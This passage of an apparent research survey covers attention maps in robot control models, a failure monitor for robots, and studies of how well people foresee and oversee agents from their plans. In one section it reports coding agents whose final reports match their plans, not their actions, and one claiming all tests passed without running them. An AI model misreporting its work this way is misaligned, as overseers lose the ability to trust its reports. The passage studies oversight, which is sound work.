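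Covering objects in the images gave the maps some support. Hiding the target object against the background lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points on average, and OpenVLA's by 48. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's by 69. Both models therefore depend on the regions their maps tend to highlight, but the relative importance of each region differs between them.

Shi and colleagues note that blocking attention shows only whether a connection is necessary. A model that loses all its images is also in a situation it never encountered in training, so its collapse doesn't show how it would react to a more ordinary fault.

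### Bright tokens at both ends

π0.5 generates its movements in batches. In the version that Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied, a batch consists of 50 action tokens, and the robot carries out the first five before generating a new batch. Earlier research had found that the first and last tokens in a batch receive extra attention, and called them *radial sinks*. The name suggests that they resemble the sinks in language models, which have large weights but small values and contribute little.

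Most of the extra attention to the two end tokens of the batch comes from their position. In the first layer, when the researchers gave the end positions to the two middle tokens without changing any token's content, the extra attention moved to the middle tokens. The effect is small on average. The two end tokens together receive 5.4% of the attention within the batch, compared with 4% if all tokens received the same amount.

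The end tokens' values are about as large as those of the other action tokens, and each end token contributes about one and a half times as much to the attention output as an average token. To test whether the robot's performance depends on these contributions, Zheng and colleagues edited pairs of tokens in every layer and ran 250 attempts at five kitchen tasks. Without edits, the robot succeeded in 113.

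| Edit | Tokens | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Block attention to them | First and last | +3.2 points |
| Set their values to zero | First and last | +2.8 points |
| Use values from another scene | First and last | −3.6 points |
| Use values from another scene | Two near the start | −28.4 points |

The first three changes are small enough to be due to chance. When the values came from two other scenes instead, the losses were 7.2 and 3.2 points, so wrong values at the ends probably do a little harm. Wrong values in two less conspicuous tokens did far more harm. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the robot carries out the actions of both tokens near the start but never reaches the last action in the batch. Still, the brightness of the end tokens was a poor guide to how much the robot's success depended on them.

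The token that does look like a sink is a marker at the start of the model's input, before the images and the instruction. In one layer it receives 78% of the attention, compared with about 1% for all the images together, and its value is small. Swapping in the value from another scene hardly changed the movements, so the value holds almost no information about the scene. Setting the value to zero changed them considerably and raised the number of successes from 107 to 140. A second experiment gave a smaller gain of 6 points. Zheng and colleagues don't know why this helps, and they report it only for this trained copy of π0.5.

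They also replaced the whole pattern of attention among the action tokens with a fixed one. For each head, they averaged how much attention a token gives to tokens one step later, two steps later and so on, and then imposed these averages in every situation. On three tasks, using averages from the other two, the robot succeeded in 42.7% of attempts, compared with 38.7% normally. When attention was equal for all action tokens, it succeeded in only 4%. The robot clearly needs the general pattern, but on these tasks it didn't need the details that vary from one moment to the next, which are what an observer would hope to read from a map. On two other tasks, the fixed pattern reduced successes out of 50 from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21.

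### A change that the map doesn't show

If an attention map explained a robot's actions, one would expect it to change when researchers alter how the robot uses what it sees. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe a case in which it hardly did. They covered the target object in the camera image and measured how much this changed the hidden activity h that leads to the action:

object awareness = ‖h(covered) − h(original)‖ / ‖h(original)‖

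In π0.5, this measure rose through the early and middle layers, then dropped in the late ones, as if information about the object were fading just before the robot acted. Each layer normally adds an update to the hidden activity. In the last third of the layers, STAR replaces each update with a running average of the current and previous ones to preserve more of the earlier information. The averaging is stronger when the arm is moving steadily and weaker when the arm is turning or making fine adjustments.

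With STAR, object awareness at the last layer rose from 0.056 to 0.087. Covering a similar number of pixels elsewhere had a smaller effect, so the network had not just become more sensitive to any damage to the image. A gradient-based map also shifted towards the target object. But the attention maps with and without STAR looked almost the same, and the share of attention on the object hardly changed.

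This makes sense because an attention map shows where a layer gets its information, while STAR changes how much of it reaches the output. Someone comparing the two maps would have missed the change.

STAR raised success rates by 4.0 points on average across three robot models and two benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues compared the attention maps only for π0.5, where the gain was 1.9 points, from 48.2% to 50.1%. Almost all of that gain came from one of five sets of tasks, and success rates fell slightly on three of the others. So the experiment shows that a map can fail to reveal a substantial change in a network's hidden activity, but it is weaker evidence that a map can fail to reveal a large change in behaviour.

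The researchers also compared STAR with a method that uses attention to find distracting parts of the image and removes them. That method helped OpenVLA but made no difference or slightly hurt performance in the other three comparisons.

### What an input does over a whole task

An attention map describes one moment, but a robot may recover from an error at that moment, or the error may affect it much later. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) therefore measured each input's importance by its effect on the whole task. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on 30 LIBERO tasks. The model has four inputs: a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, the arm's position sensors and the instruction.

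For each task, they took one successful run and split it into phases wherever the movements changed markedly. They then reran the task from the start, replacing an input during one phase, for example with an average image. The robot had to continue from the situation this caused, so its later images and movements changed too.

Removing one input at a time can be misleading when two inputs can stand in for each other. If a robot succeeds with either camera but fails with neither, removing one camera changes nothing, so each seems useless. Kim and Park started with every input replaced, then restored one input in one phase at a time, in random order, and recorded how much each one added. Each one's average contribution over many orders is its *Shapley value*. In the example, the camera restored first adds the whole improvement, so over many orders each camera averages half of it. The method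 needs many runs. A task with five phases and four inputs has 20 combinations, and 128 random orders with 21 runs each require 2,688 runs.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases at least once. In one group of tasks, the wrist camera mattered most early on and the position sensors later. A single picture from the middle of a run, like the one from the Planning Transformer, can't show such changes.

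Kim and Park tested their ranking by replacing the highest-ranked inputs first and measuring how much the robot's success fell. Their method scored 0.810 (higher is better). Ranking inputs by how much they change the next action scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. An input's immediate effect is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to its importance. Removing one input at a time scored 0.780, which is not clearly worse than the full method on this test.

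Their results also show why an input that seems unimportant may still matter. For pairs of inputs that could partly replace each other, the later one normally added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate, but it added 8.2 when the earlier one was missing. Measuring the later input only in normal runs would have underestimated its effect when the earlier one was missing.

Kim and Park's measurements are the kind that attention maps need to be checked against, though the study did not test such maps. The measurements apply to one robot model, and the division into phases depends on a single successful run per task.

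### Attention as a warning signal

Attention maps could still be used to warn someone supervising a robot that something is going wrong. For that, the maps only need to differ between good and bad runs. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this idea in *OGAM* and tested it on four robot models, including OpenVLA and π0.5.

Each time the robot model computes new movements, the monitor makes a gradient-weighted map of the model's attention to the camera image. As in the tests on language and image models, the gradients bring the map closer to what affects the output. The monitor then adds up the attention on each object and sorts it into four shares that have the same meaning in every task: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", attention on the bowl and the plate counts towards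 the first share, and a suspiciously large amount of attention on the stove would count towards the second.

The monitor compares the sequence of shares with one from a successful run. Because runs may differ in speed, it uses *dynamic time warping*, which can match one moment in a run to several in the other as long as the order stays the same. A robot that spends twice as long reaching for the bowl still matches well, but one that turns to the stove doesn't, because the stove plays no part in the successful run. A second score measures whether the whole successful sequence has appeared yet, which catches a robot that stalls at the first step. If either score stays above its threshold for three seconds, the monitor stops the robot.

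The monitor's threshold was set using only successful runs, with a target of 5% false stops. Each model attempted ten kitchen tasks with 130 reworded instructions, and success rates ranged from 48% to 92% across models. Depending on the model, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of the failed runs and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. The median stop time ranged from 5 to 12 seconds across models, in runs that could last 20 seconds.

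These are good results for a monitor trained without examples of failure, but its usefulness depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose 92 of 100 runs would succeed, and the monitor wrongly stops 5% of these and catches 87% of the 8 failures. It would stop about 12 runs, of which about 5 would have succeeded. With the same error rates, if 99 of 100 runs would succeed, more than four fifths of the stops would be mistakes.

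The stopping times also don't show whether the alarm came no later than the mistake, as Podolinsky and colleagues require, because a run here counts as failed when the robot hasn't finished within 20 seconds. Some of the alarm's accuracy may come from elapsed time, because a robot that hasn't gone through the usual sequence long after the usual time is probably stuck. The tasks also took place in familiar scenes with fixed object positions, which makes it easier to find a successful run to compare with.

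### Why a warning is not an explanation

Suppose a robot closes its gripper just beside a bowl and lifts nothing. From then on, its camera shows an unusual scene, with the gripper in the air and the bowl still on the table. This scene affects both the attention map and the next movements:

attention map ← unusual scene → wrong movements

The attention map of a failing run will differ from that of a successful one, and a monitor can use the difference to detect the failure, whether or not the attention contributed to the wrong movements. The monitor would work even if the brightest spots were attention sinks, provided the sinks also shifted when the scene became unusual. To explain the failure, a researcher would have to change the attention and see whether the robot recovers. Darwish and colleagues don't claim to explain failures. They mention the dispute over whether attention explains behaviour,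 and test only whether their signal detects failures in time.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this kind of failure, in which a robot carries on as if it were holding an object it never picked up. In their example maps, attention to the gripper and the target object was weaker in these runs than in successful ones, and more attention fell on the background. A few examples can't show how often this happens, and the maps don't show whether the weaker attention causes the robot to carry on.

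Lee and colleagues used the attention maps as Atrey and colleagues had recommended, as a source of ideas to test by other means. They split the network's hidden activity into features and found some that became strongly active around these failures. They then trained the robot models further to suppress those features and to strengthen others that were active in successful runs. The share of runs with this kind of failure fell by 21.7 percentage points on average, and the success rate rose by 22.1 points. The improvement shows that the features, or something that changed with them in training, affect the behaviour, but it does not show what role the attention itself played.

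## Do people foresee an agent's behaviour better when they see its plan?

Chung and colleagues' neural network forecast MuZero's behaviour much better when it was given the agent's plan, but it had tens of thousands of training examples. A person supervising a robot learns from far fewer and has to interpret the display while the robot is working. In one experiment, people were clearly better at foreseeing collisions when a headset showed them the path of a robot arm. In another, people read plans written by a language model and trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

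### How to test what a person foresees

A simple test is to ask a person what the agent will do next. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes an experiment in which people learned about two robots and then predicted their actions in new grid worlds. The researchers disguised the objects, for example by drawing mud as yellow squares. Otherwise, people could have used common sense to guess that a robot would go around mud, even if they had learned nothing about the robot.

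Another test is to ask whether the agent is about to fail. Here the share of correct answers can mislead, because someone who always answers "collision" catches every collision but also stops the robot every time it is safe. Researchers can correct for this with a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who answers "collision" for 80% of collisions and 20% of safe movements has a d′ of about 1.7. Someone who answers "collision" equally often for both has a d′ of 0.

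People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can predict an agent's behaviour. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) showed 119 people the first 50% to 75% of simulated moon landings, without displaying a plan, and asked whether each landing would succeed. Participants were right about 59% of the time when a neural network was flying and 68% when a human was, but believed they had done equally well on both. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, someone who always answered "success" would have done slightly better than 59%. The network tended to fly outside the landing area and then slide across the ground into it, which may have looked like a failure to people used to human pilots. Participants who were better at landing the spacecraft themselves were more confident in their forecasts, but no more accurate.

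*Seeing Thru Walls* (Gu et al., 2021) gave 18 people a headset that showed a robot behind a wall, with an arrow for its planned direction. The participants felt safer and more comfortable near the robot. This matters to people who work beside robots, but feeling safe is different from foreseeing what a robot will do, since people could feel just as safe with an arrow that was often wrong.

### A path drawn in the room

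In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to predict whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 movements in three ways. Without a display, they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. With a monitor, they saw a 3D model of the arm's whole path and could turn the view with a mouse. With a headset, they saw the path drawn over the real table and could walk around it.

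| | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per answer | – | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

The headset was clearly better than the monitor, although both showed the planned path. The monitor wasn't reliably better than no display. Many participants found it cumbersome to move around the scene with a mouse, so a plan can contain the right information and still be of little use.

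The comparison between headset and monitor is more trustworthy than the comparison of either with no display, because half of the participants used the headset first and half the monitor. Everyone took the no-display test first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with the displays. Without a display, people also had to decide while the arm was already moving.

In this experiment, a conventional motion planner computed the path in advance, and the arm followed it by construction. The 76% therefore measures how well people read a path that is certain to be right. A learned policy may depart from its plan, as Xie and colleagues' robot arm could when it ignored its own waypoints. Suppose the displayed path gave the right answer about a collision only 80% of the time, and people misread it independently of that. They would then be right in

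0.76 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.2 ≈ 66%

of cases, which is no better than with the monitor.

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) measured how efficiently 60 participants worked near a flying robot across five conditions. Wei's slides of the same title describe the four displays: lines to the robot's next destinations with arrival times, an arrow along its exact path, a flying eye that looked where the robot was heading, and a radar-like view of its position. Several of these improved efficiency. Efficiency is a more practical outcome than a correct forecast, but it can also improve just because people know where the robot is.

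### Better descriptions without better forecasts

An agent without an explicit plan can still come with an explanation of its choices. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such explanations help people who know little about AI. In the study, 124 participants followed an agent through a simple strategy game where it had to choose one of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with "reward bars", and a fourth saw all three.

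The reward bars split the value of an action by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

For example, one bar showed the points the agent expected for destroying enemy forts, and another showed the penalty it expected for damaging friendly ones. The agent chose the action with the highest total, so the bars showed numbers it used to decide.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. The difference between these two groups accounts for about 12% of the variation in their scores. Across all participants, seeing reward bars, with or without saliency maps, accounts for about 5% of the variation. Seeing saliency maps accounts for about 2%, which could be due to chance.

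The reward bars also revealed a flaw that was hard to notice from the agent's play. The agent predicted penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit friendly units at random during training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars.

No type of explanation consistently improved predictions of the agent's next target. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly. At three others, the agent's choice was counterintuitive and no group did better than random guessing. At another three, people with both types of explanation did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to take everything into account, when a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" gave the right answer. The group with both also ran out of time 17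 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

This is a hard test for the explanations because participants had to predict each choice before seeing the maps or bars for it. An explanation could help only with later choices, and 14 decisions may be too few to learn from. If people had seen the bars first, they could have picked the action with the highest total, and the study would have tested only whether they can read a bar chart.

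Matching a saliency map to an agent's behaviour is easier than predicting that behaviour. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people who judged whether maps matched short clips of Pac-Man were right in 56.5% of the earlier trials and 65.5% of the later ones. They had already seen what Pac-Man did, so this result doesn't show that the maps help people predict it.

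### Plans that look right

A written plan is easier to read than a saliency map, but its neat steps may give people too much confidence in it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. Some participants could only read the plans, while others could edit them. Some people in each group could also correct the assistant's actions as it worked.

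After reading each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5 and counted trust as *calibrated* if a person trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change neither the plans nor the actions.

| Task | Grade of plan | People who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
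|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted the three flawed plans and 87% trusted the three correct ones, so reading the plans barely helped them tell the two kinds apart. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

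The table also shows that a plan's grade is an imperfect guide to what the assistant will do. The credit card plan was flawed, but the task usually succeeded, so people who trusted the plan were mostly right about the outcome. The plan for Japan was correct, but the assistant then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Across all groups, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan ended with a wrong result. Nearly all of these runs failed because the assistant got the details of an action wrong or couldn't produce a valid action, and neither problem was visible in the plan.

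Even the error in the currency plan was easy to miss. The plan put two transactions into one step, although the assistant could perform only one action per step. The instructions explained this rule, but a reader who checked only whether the plan mentioned both transactions would have found nothing wrong.

This is strong evidence that people misplace their trust in plausible plans, but not that the plans caused the trust. Every participant saw a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have trusted the assistant without one. Adding a group that saw no plan would settle this. Comparing that group's forecasts of success with those of the other groups would also show whether seeing a plan improved the forecasts.

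### When the agent leaves its plan

Coding agents depart from their plans routinely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans in 2,646 real sessions with logs of what the agents did. They sorted planned and actual steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured

divergence = 1 − (longest run of planned steps found in the log in the same order, gaps allowed) / (number of planned steps)

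If an agent plans to read, write and run a test, but only reads and writes, the divergence is 1/3. The average divergence was 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. A language model extracted these steps from the agents' prose, and about a fifth of the steps it extracted weren't in the plan, so both figures may be too high.

Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later when the agent had departed further from its plan, so treating every departure as a warning wouldn't have helped a supervisor here. Many departures were probably sensible reactions to what the agent found in the code.

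More worryingly, the agents' final reports can hide a departure from the plan. The further an agent had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a log that contains every planned step in order must match the report at least as well as the plan does. But in the sessions with the largest departures, the reports typically resembled the plan more than the log, which the measure doesn't guarantee. A developer who checks such a report against the plan may find that they agree and wrongly conclude that the agent followed the plan.

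Some reports also describe results the agent never checked. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

### What helps people find mistakes

In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, people's trust in the plans was calibrated in about 50% of cases, whether or not they could edit them. Editing raised the success rate of the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but people also made some correct plans worse. They found editing mentally demanding and were less confident in the plans afterwards, but they were no better at judging them. People in the moon-landing experiment had become more confident, also without judging better.

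Correcting the assistant while it worked helped more with the trip to Japan, where the mistake appeared only during execution. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, it raised success from 6% to 23%. Most people still missed the mistake, and the benefit was inconsistent across the six tasks.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better display for Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, each action and screenshots. The 12 participants in their first study could edit the plan and take over the browser, but 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive.

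In a second study, 12 people used different summaries to check an agent's finished tasks. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary of the process seems to encourage people to accept wrong answers, because a sequence of steps can be sensible even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

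The final display therefore listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers compared it with the original display in a third study, with 12 people. They measured the differences using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, with a correction for small samples. People found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but their overall accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). These estimates are rough because the study was so small, but they are a good reason not to judge a display by its users' confidence.

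### Knowing when to step in

A person also has to notice a problem in time to act on it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising a web agent on sites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Supervision helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but dividing their attention between the two sides made them less aware of the manipulation. One participant wanted the agent to highlight important terms instead of displaying its thoughts in a long text.

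Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that an agent's displayed reasoning helped only those who could keep up with it and understand it. Practitioners also watched the agent less closely as they gained confidence in it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers tended to trust agents when working with unfamiliar code, where they were least able to judge a plan. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe lapses in their own attention but might not recognise one as it happened.

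Asking for approval before every action doesn't solve this, because people get used to the requests and start approving them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. It also cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often but interrupted them more often too. So fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less supervision, though the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

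With physical robots, people also have to judge when to intervene. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) tested a button that lets people tell a robot to make a new plan. The button helped with failures that the robot couldn't detect itself. But younger users found it hard to predict the robot's next action, which made it hard to choose when to press the button. Some people didn't notice a failure even while standing nearby and watching.
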